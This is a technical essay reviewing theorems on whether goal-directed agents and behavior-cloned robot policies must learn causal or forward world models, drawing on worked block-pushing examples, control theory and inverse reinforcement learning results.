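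The general proof works backwards from the utility. Once the observer knows how a variable affects the utility, they can infer from the agent's choices what affects that variable, then repeat the step further up the graph. For almost all environments, the optimal policies under every mixture of local interventions determine the graph and all the probabilities upstream of the utility. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes only the spread of another and leaves the average utility of every choice the same. The theorem also excludes tasks in which one choice is best in every state. If the same grip were best for wet and dry blocks, the robot would always use it, and the observer could infer nothing from its choices.

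Real agents are not optimal. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible by at most δ under every change, the error in each recovered probability grows in proportion to δ, as long as δ is small. In the washer example, a robot with δ = 0.05 may choose either grip when q is between 0.68 and 0.75, so the estimate of 0.7 could come out anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74. Errors of this size can hide a weak influence. If washing reduced the share of dry blocks only from 58% to 56%, the observer could not distinguish the washer from a lamp, and the recovered graph might lack the arrow between washing and dryness.

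### Tasks in which actions change the environment

In their proof, Richens and Everitt assume that the task is *unmediated*, which means that no variable is both downstream of the decision and upstream of the utility. For example, the robot's choice of grip does not make a block wet or dry. The decision affects the score only directly, through a utility function that the observer knows from the start. The recovered model therefore covers things the decision does not affect, like washers and wet blocks. Richens and Everitt assume, rather than derive, that the decision itself matters.

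Classification fits this description because labeling an image does not change what is in it, but pushing a block does not fit because a push affects the score only by moving the block. Richens and Everitt state that their theorems exclude Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting on its environment step by step. The theorems therefore do not cover a forward model of the agent's own actions, although the paper's title might suggest otherwise. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction could be removed, since it mainly served to simplify the proofs.

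*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents capable of adapting to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, even when their actions affect the environment. How much this tells us about the effects of actions depends on the assumptions. An earlier workshop paper by the same pair, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, lists nine. For example, the observer must know all the variables and the utility function, and have access to the optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions. The observer must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities.

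In one example, an AI system controls a sprinkler. It knows what month it is, and its score goes up if the grass is wet and down if it uses the sprinkler. Given how the sprinkler and rain wet the grass, the method recovers how likely rain is in each month. It can also recover indirect effects. If a robot pushes a block that may knock over a glass, the observer has to know how pushes move the block, but can infer from the robot's choices how the block's position affects the glass.

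Among the theorems about robustness, Ceriscioli and Mohan's result for tasks with several steps comes closest to showing that an agent has a forward model. They take two successive steps, treat the earlier action as one more chance variable, and examine the agent's choice at the later step. The observer no longer needs to know how an action affects the variables of the next step, because the method recovers those probabilities, which together make up the transition function. Suppose a robot pushes a block while its camera is covered and must then choose where to close its gripper. The best place depends on where the push has probably left the block, so the robot's choices under various changes in conditions can reveal what the push does.

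The conditions are severe, however. The agent must choose optimally under every mixture of interventions on the variables of both steps, including the variables it can't see. The workshop paper leaves agents with some regret to later work, and the work its procedure requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. The transition probabilities must also stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate this with a farm's irrigation system. In the rainy season the soil is already saturated, so in data from two rainy days irrigation would appear to have no effect on soil moisture, but it does have an effect in the dry season.

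### Policies trained on one set of demonstrations

All these results require a good policy for every change, or a single policy that takes a description of the change as an input. A behavior-cloned policy normally has no such input. On the production line, a policy that sees neither the device nor the block and receives no description must choose the same grip whether the washer is held off or on. The dry grip loses 0.8 in expected score when the washer is on, and the wet grip loses 0.4 when it is off, so the policy cannot meet a tight regret bound, whatever it has learned.

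A policy that can see the device does better, but reveals no more about causes. Suppose the demonstrators used the dry grip when the device was off and the wet grip when it was on. A policy cloned from them would do the same. This is the best possible policy under normal conditions without seeing the block, and it is the same for a washer and a lamp. If the device then got stuck on, the policy would keep using the wet grip. That would be right 90% of the time with a washer, but with a lamp, 58% of the blocks would still be dry.

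Richens and Everitt draw a general conclusion from cases of this kind. A trained policy is a function of its training data, so no training method can guarantee robustness to these changes unless the data, together with whatever assumptions the method builds in, determine the causal structure. For behavior cloning, then, the theorem is more useful as a limit on what a policy can have learned than as evidence that it has learned anything. (Demonstrations are not just passive records, because the demonstrator acts on the world, but they can also mislead a learner if the demonstrator knew something that the robot can't see.)

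A cloned policy might still cope with some changes, thanks to its pretraining or to varied demonstrations. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to a smaller set of changes would reveal part of the causal model. The policy would have to be tested under those changes, and the results so far are not encouraging. OpenVLA and π0 failed on LIBERO when objects were moved, which is one of Richens and Everitt's examples of a local intervention.

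### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older than these theorems. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that responds to a system so as to keep some outcome under control. The title became a slogan in cybernetics and cognitive science, but the theorem proves much less. As Richens and Everitt point out, it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". For example, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good responses may work perfectly well, but its response is not a function of the state.

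Conant and Ashby also use the word "model" in a weak sense, to mean a mapping from the states of the system to those of the regulator, so that the regulator behaves like a simplified version of the system. A constant function qualifies, and so does any deterministic policy that sees the full state, since such a policy maps states to actions. A table with one stored action for each state would be a model even if it contained no information about what the actions do. The theorem therefore cannot help to decide whether a reactive policy has a forward model.

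Conant and Ashby concluded that it was pointless to design a regulator without first building a model. Artificial life researchers have since built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, as Brooks did in robotics.

### Models of disturbances

The *internal model principle* from control theory, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, is related to the slogan but more exact. Its central claim, as summarized in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), is that under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of outside disturbances must contain a model of the system that causes them. The controller can use this model to generate signals that cancel the disturbances.

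An integral controller is the simplest example. Suppose the table tilts, so that the block slides d centimeters downhill at every step, and let x be its distance downhill from the target. The robot pushes uphill with strength u, and a push of strength 1 moves the block b centimeters:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + d − b·uₜ

A controller that pushes only in proportion to the distance, with u = 0.5x, never gets the block to the target. If d is 2 and b is 1, the block comes to rest 4 centimeters away, where the push exactly balances the slide. An integral controller adds a running total, z:

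uₜ = 0.5·xₜ + zₜ

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + 0.1·xₜ

The total keeps changing until x settles at 0. From then on z supplies the whole push, so b·z must equal d, and z is 2. The controller now contains a number that matches the disturbance and, like the disturbance, stays constant. This is the internal model. (To cancel a disturbance that swings back and forth, a controller would have to be able to oscillate at the same frequency.)

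If the block is heavier, so that b is 0.5, the same controller with the same settings still brings it to the target, and z settles at 4. But z would also settle at 4 if b were 1 and the table were steep enough to make d equal to 4, so z alone can't be used to tell a weak push from a steep table. As with the linear quadratic regulator, the engineer used knowledge of what pushes do to choose the settings, whereas the internal model is a model of the tilt.

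The usual proof divides the world into a controller, a *plant* that the controller acts on (here, the block) and an environment that produces the disturbances. The environment receives no input from the controller or the plant, so a model of the environment cannot be a model of what the controller's actions do. Baltieri and colleagues also criticize two of the proof's assumptions. One is that the controller stops responding to the plant once the plant is on target. This fails if there is noise, because the controller has to keep reacting to hold the plant within its margin of error. The other is that each state of the environment eventually goes with exactly one state of the plant and controller, which they find hard to justify in practice. Without that assumption, they prove only that the controller models the whole system of environment, plant and controller. To obtain this "model", the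 proof keeps the controller's part of the overall state and discards the rest.

A policy without memory cannot store z. If the tilt isn't visible in the image, such a policy always pushes with the same strength when the block is on the target, so it can hold the block there for at most one tilt angle. A policy that also receives earlier images could learn to compensate by copying a demonstrator who pushed harder whenever the block didn't move. It would then have a model of the tilt, but it might still not predict what a different push would do.

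### Models that the observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues replaced Conant and Ashby's theorem with one that covers every good regulator. They describe the agent and its environment as deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. An observer decides which joint states count as good, such as those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the system never leaves once it is there.

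The observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs. When the agent is in a certain state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with that state in the set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new beliefs include every possibility that the old beliefs, the action and the reading leave open. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and so always "believes" that everything is as it should be. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change as the evidence rules out suspects. Virgo and colleagues accept that it may not be sensible to take the doorstop's model seriously, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer has to begin with a model.

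The observer supplies the transition function, which matters more for the question of forward models. The theorem starts from the rule by which the environment responds to actions and shows that the agent's behavior is consistent with believing that rule. In the block task, a policy that pushes right until the block reaches the target, and then stops, keeps the block from going past the target on both the ordinary table and the one with the hidden ratchet. It is a good regulator on both, so under the theorem it has a model of the ordinary table and, equally, a model of the ratchet. This falls short even of a recoverable model, because the observer gets back only the transition function they put in.

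### What an agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets like those in the theorem about goals but assumes less about the agent. The agent may choose at random, and only its average regret over all the bets has to be low. Suppose one side of a bet has a 70% chance of success and the other 30%. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.4w, so its regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible, is 0.57w. If its regret is 0.04, it picks the worse side only 7% of the time. On bets close to even, picking the worse side adds little regret, so almost nothing can be inferred from low regret about which side the agent picks. From this relation, Nayebi derives a bound on the average error of the recovered transition probabilities, which tightens as the number of tries increases. With a single try, an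 agent does not need an accurate model. Nayebi connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem, since even a constant policy can be good enough for immediate control.

Replacing the worst case with an average makes the premise more realistic but weakens the conclusion. The average covers every combination of state, action and next state, and in a large environment nearly all of these are impossible transitions. Suppose an environment has 400 states and every action has one certain result. An agent with no information about the environment could always bet that the transition in question is rare, then wander at random until it has made the required number of tries. It would lose nearly all its bets on the one transition in 400 that does happen and win all the others, so its average regret would be about 0.0025. The procedure would recover a probability of zero for every transition,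 and the average error would also be 0.0025. Nayebi's bound holds here even though the agent has no model. Low average regret is therefore evidence of a model only when it is low compared with the share of transitions that can happen.

Nayebi's results on memory concern agents that do not see the full state. They rely on *tests*, each made up of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observations that might follow. The agent bets on whether a test would succeed. Suppose a robot has pushed a block behind a screen with either one push or two, and the final image is the same in both cases. The test is to push once more and see whether the block comes out on the other side. This happens 90% of the time after two earlier pushes and 10% of the time after one. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, so by the formula for regret, its average regret over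 the two cases is 0.44 however it bets. To do better, it has to remember something that distinguishes one push from two. Nayebi proves general results of this kind, in which an agent with low average regret must have different memories for histories that require clearly different predictions.

This goes beyond recovering a model from behavior. The distinction has to be present in the agent's memory when it bets, so a probe could in principle find it there. But the memory needs to contain only that distinction. A counter that registers one push or two and a table that gives the right bet for each would be enough, and neither would represent the block's movement. The tests also query the agent directly about what would follow a given sequence of actions. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must separate internal states that its goals never test. Behavior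 cloning includes no such tests, and it rewards a policy for remembering the number of pushes only if the demonstrator's next action depended on it.

A policy that receives only the current image cannot distinguish the two histories. Nayebi's results imply that it will bet badly, not that it has a hidden memory of its pushes. A policy that receives the last few images has the same limitation for anything that happened before them. When the current image shows everything that matters, an agent can bet well without memory, so the results on memory do not imply that it has any.

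## How much a single-task policy reveals about its environment

The theorems so far concern agents that face many goals, changes or bets, but many cloned policies do only one task, such as pushing a block to a fixed target. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate exactly how many bits of information an observer could learn about an environment from one such policy, provided it is the best possible policy for its task.

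### One ranking per state

In the smallest version of the problem, the block is either on the target or off it, and at each step the robot either pushes or holds still. The environment then consists of four probabilities, one for each action in each situation. Each is the chance that the block will be on the target at the next step. The observer starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each probability. The robot earns a reward for every step the block spends on the target.

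Suppose the best policy is to push when the block is off the target and hold still when it is on. The observer can conclude that pushing works better than holding still when the block is off the target and worse when it is on. Each conclusion rules out half of the remaining environments, so the policy carries two bits of information. It reveals little about how well pushing works. The observer's estimate of the chance that a push brings the block onto the target rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1, but the true chance could still be almost anything.

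The general result concerns an environment with n states and m actions, which the agent observes fully, and any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere. A deterministic policy without memory picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ such policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of them is the best policy in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, and the information gained is

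log₂(mⁿ) = n · log₂ m bits

To see why the shares are equal, take two policies that differ in a single state, where one pushes left and the other pushes right. In any environment where the left-pushing policy is best, swap the effects of the two commands in that state. The right-pushing policy now produces the same movements that the left-pushing one did before the swap. Every other policy likewise has a counterpart that reproduces its old movements, so the right-pushing policy is best in the new environment. The swap only exchanges entries in a list of probabilities, and repeating it restores the original environment, so it preserves the volume of any region of environments. The two policies are therefore best in regions of equal volume. If policies differ in several states, the same argument works with a swap in each.

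Harwood and colleagues show that the environments in which two policies tie have zero volume, so ties don't spoil the count. The difference in reward between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities (roughly, one described by a power series), and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because for any two policies one can construct an environment where one of them does better.

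The result holds whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, its average reward, or a sum in which later rewards count for less. It also holds for an agent that cares only about the next step, as long as it might start in any state, so the number of bits doesn't measure how far ahead the agent plans. Richens and colleagues proved that agents with only immediate goals reveal no bound on any transition probability. Both results can be true because an observer can learn that one probability exceeds another without being able to bound either.

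### 200 bits and 39,600 unknowns

A policy that picks one of 4 actions in each of 100 states takes 200 bits to specify, two for each state. Specifying the environment's dynamics takes far more. Each of the 400 state-action pairs has a probability for each of the 100 next states. These probabilities must sum to 1, so 99 of them are free to vary, which gives 39,600 free parameters in total. Recording only whether each parameter is above or below some threshold would take 39,600 bits.

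Two hundred bits is also exactly the size of the policy written out as a table, with one of four actions for each of 100 states. A deterministic policy of this kind cannot reveal more, because Harwood and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the number of policies is an upper bound whatever the observer believed beforehand. Their main theorem shows that a completely ignorant observer reaches this bound, since the observer learns something new about the environment from every entry in the table.

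They describe the result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimal behavior requires, but make no claim about the model's form. It is a model only in the sense that an observer can recover information about the environment from the policy. The observer recovers only which action is best in each state, and a lookup table contains all of that information.

### Structure, goals and mistakes

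Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem from a uniform prior to any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabeled separately in each state. Real tables don't meet this condition, because a command that moves a block to the right on one square almost certainly does so on the next square too.

Such regularities can reduce the number of bits in a policy while making it reveal far more about the environment. Suppose the table is a grid of 10 by 10 squares, and the observer already knows that each of four commands moves the block one square in a different direction, the same everywhere. The observer doesn't know which command goes with which direction, which leaves 24 possibilities, or 4.6 bits. If the target is in the middle, the best policy has to use all four commands, so the observer can work out the complete dynamics. If the target is in the top left corner, the policy needs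 only the commands for left and up, so the observer can't tell which of the other two moves the block down. In the unstructured world, 200 bits revealed very little, but here 4.6 bits are enough to complete a perfect model because the observer already knew most of it.

The observer also has to know the goal. In the two-state example, an observer who wasn't sure whether the robot wanted the block on the target or off it would get one bit from the policy instead of two. They would know that pushing helps in only one of the two situations, but not which one.

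More tasks raise the upper limit, since ten policies for the same 100-state environment could together carry up to 2,000 bits. How much they add depends on the tasks. With only two states, every task of the kind Harwood and colleagues consider amounts to keeping the block on the target or keeping it off, and the best policy for one is the reverse of the best policy for the other. Adding more of these tasks would never reveal that a push works 70% of the time. The bets that Richens and colleagues devised would reveal it, but they cannot be expressed as rewards for being in certain states.

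The assumption of exact optimality is harder to justify for a cloned policy. Harwood and colleagues leave to later work policies that are near-optimal, act randomly, have memory or see only part of the state. A rough calculation suggests that occasional mistakes would not invalidate the result. If a policy chose one of the three wrong actions at random in a tenth of the 100 states, it would still carry about 137 bits. Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and a policy trained on demonstrations from part of the table may be wrong nearly everywhere else.

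### Different dynamics, same controller

A continuous version of the block task shows how different two environments can be and still call for the same policy. Let x be the block's distance from the target and u the robot's push, with

x′ = a·x + b·u

If the robot does nothing, the distance is multiplied by a at every step. The robot minimizes the sum of x² + u² over all future steps. In the earlier one-step example, a was 1 and only b was unknown, but now the observer has to find both a and b.

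The total future cost under the best control is P·x² for some constant P. The best push therefore minimizes x² + u² + P·(a·x + b·u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −K·x, with K = abP / (1 + b²P)

and substituting this push back into the cost gives

P = 1 + a²P / (1 + b²P)

This is the one-dimensional form of the Riccati equation. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) gives the form for any number of variables. If a and b are both 1, the one-dimensional equation becomes P² = P + 1, so P is about 1.618 and the gain K is P / (1 + P), or about 0.618.

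Other systems have the same gain. The two equations together imply that P = 1 + aK/b, and using this to eliminate P leaves

ab·(1 − K²) = (1 + b² − a²)·K

For this gain, 1 − K² equals K, so the condition simplifies to a² + ab − b² = 1. When b is 2, a is √6 − 1, or about 1.45, and when b is 0.5, a is about 0.90.

| a | b | Distance after one step with no push | Best gain, no deadline | Distance after one step with the best push | Best gain for the last push before a deadline |
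|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 90% | 0.618 | 59% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.618 | 38% | 0.50 |
| 1.45 | 2 | 145% | 0.618 | 21% | 0.58 |

Without control, the block drifts back towards the target in the first system, stays where it is in the second and moves away from the target in the third. The best controller is the same function in all three, and so is any policy that copies it perfectly. An observer who had only the policy could not tell whether the block was in a shallow bowl or on top of a dome, even if they knew the exact task and that the policy was optimal.

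Watching the block move would provide the missing information needed to determine a and b. If each push leaves 38% of the distance, then a − 0.618b = 0.382, and only a = b = 1 satisfies both this equation and the condition on the gain. The recordings alone would not be enough, because the same controller would produce identical recordings with a ≈ 1.62 and b = 2, although it would no longer be the best one.

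Ziemann and Sandberg prove a general version of this for linear systems with entirely unknown dynamics, under a mild technical condition. Data from the optimal controller leave some directions of change in the dynamics undetermined. The number of such directions equals the number of state variables times the number of controls, so with six state variables and two controls, 12 directions are undetermined in a space of 48 unknown parameters. But any small change along these directions alters the optimal controller. The data and the knowledge that the controller is optimal are therefore enough together to identify the dynamics, at least among systems close to the true one.

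A deadline also helps identify the system from the policy. With one push left, the robot minimizes u² + x′², and the best gain is ab / (1 + b²), which differs between the three systems. A policy that takes the remaining time as an input would therefore reveal which system it controls. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) studies problems with a deadline in continuous time and derives a condition under which an observer can identify the dynamics and the cost jointly, within a suitably normalized class. Some normalization is unavoidable, because doubling the weights on both distance and effort does not change the best controller. When the condition fails, other costs can lead to the same behavior.

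### Inferring dynamics from an expert's choices

In practice, an observer often has recordings of a good but imperfect expert. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses such recordings to estimate the true dynamics, with hospital treatment as its main application. It assumes that the reward is known and the expert is close to optimal. The method estimates transition probabilities from counts in the data, then adjusts them until every action the expert took in a state is better, by a set margin, than every action the expert avoided there. Infinitely many sets of probabilities satisfy these constraints, so the method picks the one closest to the count-based estimates, while a Bayesian variant samples from all of them.

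Benac and colleagues' results fit the idea that behavior reveals rankings much more readily than probabilities. In a simulated grid with 25 states and 4 actions, planning with the counts alone gave the best action in 31% of states, and adding the constraints raised this to 56%. But the total error in the transition probabilities fell only from 141 to 137. The Bayesian variant found the best action in 64% of states, compared with 29% without the constraints, while the error stayed close to 160. The constraints improved the probabilities more in randomly generated environments, where the error fell from 111 to 102. The improved estimates also helped somewhat when the researchers changed the grid's reward, raising the share of states with the best action from 34% to 45%. In the hospital data, clinicians had never given intravenous treatment to patients in one state, and the method's predictions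 of what would follow that treatment were close to uniform.

An expert chooses actions based on beliefs about their effects, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) therefore treats the agent's reward, its beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics as three separate unknowns. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine estimate the beliefs by looking for the dynamics under which a person's apparently poor actions would have been nearly optimal.

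Their method assumes that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each action's expected value. This makes behavior more informative than a deterministic policy would be. Suppose one step remains, success is worth 1, and a person believes that pushing works 70% of the time and holding still 20%. Under this rule, they push 62% of the time, and an observer can use that frequency to infer that the two success probabilities differ by 0.5. If the person always pushed, the observer could infer only which action they thought was more likely to work. However, the inference depends on the rule, and people hesitate for many other reasons.

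Reddy and colleagues also have to know the reward for each training task, because they found that leaving it unknown usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn. Even with a known reward, a single task isn't enough, because the fitted model may predict the best possible outcome whatever the person does. They therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really produce. In simulations, where they knew the user's beliefs, adding tasks made the recovered model more accurate.

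They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft at one of nine sites. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this inferred model to work out where each player was trying to go, and replaced the player's command with one that would have the intended effect in the real game. Players then landed successfully more often and crashed less. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the method had identified their beliefs. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed, and slow reactions could cause the same crashes as underestimating gravity. The inferred models also had at most seven adjustable parameters for continuous tasks such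 as this one.

A more basic difficulty with cloned policies is that the method assumes the agent chooses actions by consulting a model, then looks for the model that fits best. That assumption is reasonable for a person landing a spacecraft. But if a policy copied a player's choices perfectly, the method would infer the same slow-running game from it, even if the policy were a lookup table from situations to thruster commands.

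## What copying demonstrations can and cannot teach about consequences

A policy that copied every choice a demonstrator makes, including how often they make it, would be the best possible result of behavior cloning. With unlimited demonstrations, a flexible enough network and perfect training, cloning would produce exactly that. Its target is p(a | h), the probability that the demonstrator takes action a after history h. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, derives this by splitting the average loss into two parts:

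average loss = H(A | H) + D(p ‖ π)

H(A | H) is the conditional entropy of the demonstrator's actions, which measures how unpredictable they are given the history. D(p ‖ π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrator's and is zero when they match. Training can reduce only the divergence. If a demonstrator pushes right 90% of the time and left otherwise, the lowest possible loss is about 0.33 per step, and a policy reaches it by pushing right 90% of the time. Learning what the pushes do could not lower the loss further.

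Demonstrators usually know what their pushes will do, and this knowledge shapes p(a | h). Suppose one demonstrator never pushes a block outwards when it is within 5 centimeters of the table's edge, because they foresee that it would fall. Another behaves the same way because a supervisor told them to, but doesn't know the reason. Both produce the same p(a | h), so cloning has the same target. That target excludes the dangerous pushes but contains no information about the fall they would cause. It also doesn't constrain the policy at histories that neither demonstrator reaches, such as those where a block already hangs over the edge.

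### Imagining a future and then acting

Some developers train robot policies to predict a future image or state and to infer the action from it. Yu calls these *world-action models*. Such a model has a future predictor, P(y | h), where y is what comes next, and an inverse model, P(a | h, y), which gives the action the demonstrator probably took if y came next. To act, the robot samples a future from the predictor and then an action from the inverse model.

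Suppose demonstrators push a block hard 80% of the time and gently 20% of the time. The block reaches the target after 70% of hard pushes and 20% of gentle ones, which makes 60% overall. When the block arrives, the push was hard in 93% of cases, and when it doesn't, in 60%. A world-action model that has learned these figures imagines success 60% of the time and failure 40% of the time, so it pushes hard with probability

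0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.8

which is how often the demonstrators did. Yu proves that this always happens in the ideal case, for single actions and for action chunks. The model imagines failures as often as they occurred and then does whatever usually preceded them, so its forecasts do nothing to improve its choices.

The proof assumes that the robot samples futures in proportion to their predicted probability. A robot that always imagined the most likely future would always imagine success, and would push hard 93% of the time. A separate program that scored the imagined futures and kept the best would also change the policy.

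Yu also proves that for any world-action model, however well trained, some direct policy behaves identically in every environment, so behavior alone cannot show that a policy forecasts anything. But the theorem doesn't limit the size or form of the direct policy, and Yu allows that a network of limited size, with limited data, might learn a good policy more easily by predicting the future first. If cloned policies do have forward models, this is the most plausible reason, since the training target doesn't require one.

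### Forecasts that ignore the action

The future predictor in a world-action model makes closed-loop predictions. It gives the block a 60% chance of reaching the target whether the robot is about to push hard or gently. Yu calculates how much a predictor of this kind must miss. Let do(a) mean that someone sets the action to a, whatever the demonstrator would have chosen. Averaged over the candidate actions, the divergence between the true outcome probabilities, P(y | h, do(a)), and the predictor's single forecast is at least

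I(A; Y | H)

This gap is the *mutual information* between action and outcome, or how much knowing the action helps predict the outcome. If a test uses hard and gentle pushes equally often, the best single forecast is 45%, and the gap is 0.19 bits. It would be 1 bit if hard pushes always worked and gentle ones never did, and zero if both worked equally often. A perfect forward model has no such gap, but more data and larger networks cannot close it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for video prediction and adds that planning depends on it.

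The two halves of a world-action model contain more information together than the predictor does alone. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | h, a) = P(y | h) · P(a | h, y) / p(a | h)

For success after a hard push, this gives 0.6 × 0.93 / 0.8 = 0.7, which is correct. A planner could make this calculation for both pushes and would then always push hard. An ordinary world-action model never makes it, and a directly cloned policy could not, because it has learned only the denominator, 0.8, which isn't enough to work out how often either push succeeds.

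### What recordings leave open

Even the 0.7 describes only what followed when the demonstrators chose to push hard. It equals P(y | h, do(a)), the probability of the outcome if a hard push were imposed, under three conditions that Yu takes from causal inference. *Consistency* means that the recorded outcome of an action is what imposing it would have produced. *Positivity* means that the demonstrators sometimes take action *a* after history *h*. *Conditional exchangeability* means that, among cases with the same history, the demonstrators' choice of action is unrelated to what each action would have led to.

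The table with the hidden ratchet violates positivity, because no demonstrator ever pushes left on it. Exchangeability can fail even when the data contain many examples of every action. Suppose a motor under the table starts at random half the time, and the demonstrator, who can hear it, pushes right exactly when it runs. The block moves right whenever the demonstrator pushes and otherwise stays still. This could happen on one table because the push moves the block and the motor has no effect, and on another because the motor drags the block and the push has no effect. Silent recordings from the two tables would be identical. But a robot that pushed right without hearing the motor would see the block move every time on the first table and half the time on the second. More silent recordings would not help, but a microphone would.

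Yu also shows how much a learner can lose by not knowing what an untried action does. Suppose the demonstrators always drag the block with a finger on top, which earns half a point. Pushing it from the side would earn a full point on one table and nothing on another. Nobody has tried this, so a learner that has only the recordings cannot tell the tables apart and must push with the same probability p on both. Compared with the best policy, it loses (1 − p)/2 on the first table and p/2 on the second. The larger loss is at least 1/4, which the learner can achieve by tossing a fair coin to choose between pushing and dragging. Behavior cloning copies the dragging, so p is 0 and the larger loss is 1/2. One trial push would reveal which table it is and remove the loss.

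The example is deliberately simple. One trial is enough to learn the outcome only because the outcome is certain, and pretraining might give the policy a reasonable guess at it, which the demonstrations cannot.

Less consistent demonstrators would reveal more about the consequences of actions. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) replaced an expert's action with a random one in a fraction σ of cases. When σ is zero, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and even unlimited data cannot separate the environment's response from the expert's hidden intentions. Random actions help satisfy both of Yu's harder conditions because they ensure that every action sometimes occurs and don't depend on what the expert knows or wants.

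Ghosh trained models to predict the next state in three simulated tasks for several agents, then tested them on an adversarial policy very different from the expert's. As σ rose from 0.01 to 0.99, the prediction error fell in all three tasks, by up to a factor of 100 in one of them. But when Ghosh rearranged the layouts, the error grew with σ, from a median of 1.9 times the error on the training layout to 5.3 times. The models had learned from random actions only how things move within a familiar layout.

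These models were trained to predict next states from actions, so the results show what information varied demonstrations contain. Cloning would learn something else from the same data. With σ at 0.5, a cloned policy would learn to act at random half the time. Human demonstrators also vary their actions, but often for reasons the cameras don't record, such as the feel of a loose grip.

### What an action chunk has to contain

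The best argument that cloning teaches prediction concerns policies that output action chunks. Suppose a demonstrator pushes a block into the gripper, and the push slips 30% of the time. The demonstrator regrasps after a slip and lifts otherwise. A one-step policy pushes, receives the next image, and then regrasps or lifts depending on what the image shows, so it doesn't need to encode how often pushes slip. A policy that outputs both actions at once must choose the second before it can observe the result of the first. If it matches the demonstrations, it gives "push, lift" a probability of 0.7 and "push, regrasp" a probability of 0.3, so its output distribution includes the slip rate.

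In general, where o is the observation that follows the first action,

p(a₁, a₂ | h) = p(a₁ | h) · Σₒ P(o | h, a₁) · p(a₂ | h, a₁, o)

A forward model predicts the factor P(o | h, a₁). *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines a chunked policy as one that simulates a one-step policy on a model of the dynamics and outputs the resulting actions. The chunk therefore changes when the dynamics change, even if the one-step policy stays the same.

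A one-step policy would be the same for all three linear systems in the previous section, because their best controllers all had a gain of 0.618. But the first push leaves a different share of the distance in each system (59%, 38% or 21%), so the second push in a chunk would be 0.36, 0.24 or 0.13 times the original distance, respectively. An observer who knew the task, and knew that the demonstrator was optimal, could work out the dynamics completely from the two pushes.

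The chunk still contains a closed-loop prediction, and the 0.3 combines the chance of a slip with the demonstrator's reaction to it. If only 20% of pushes slipped, but the demonstrator also regrasped needlessly after one in eight good pushes, the chunks would have the same probabilities. If the demonstrator reacted the same way to slips and good pushes, the chunks would contain no information about the slip rate.

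The 0.3 applies only to the kind of push it was computed for. If the demonstrators also pushed gently at times, and only 5% of those pushes slipped, a correct chunk distribution would reflect that too. An observer could divide the probability of "gentle push, regrasp" by the probability of a gentle push and get 0.05. Under Yu's conditions, both figures would be forward-model predictions. But such predictions would cover only pushes that the demonstrators made, and only consequences that changed what they did next. If nobody pushed from the opposite side, the data would be the same whether such a push always slipped or never did.

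A network also may not need to represent slipping to output the right chunks. In the training data, 30% of the chunks that follow a certain kind of image are "push, regrasp", and a network can learn that frequency as a fact about commands. In a policy with a flow-matching action head, the frequency need only exist as the share of random starting arrays that the head turns into "push, regrasp". An action head that had memorized the chunks could produce the same share.

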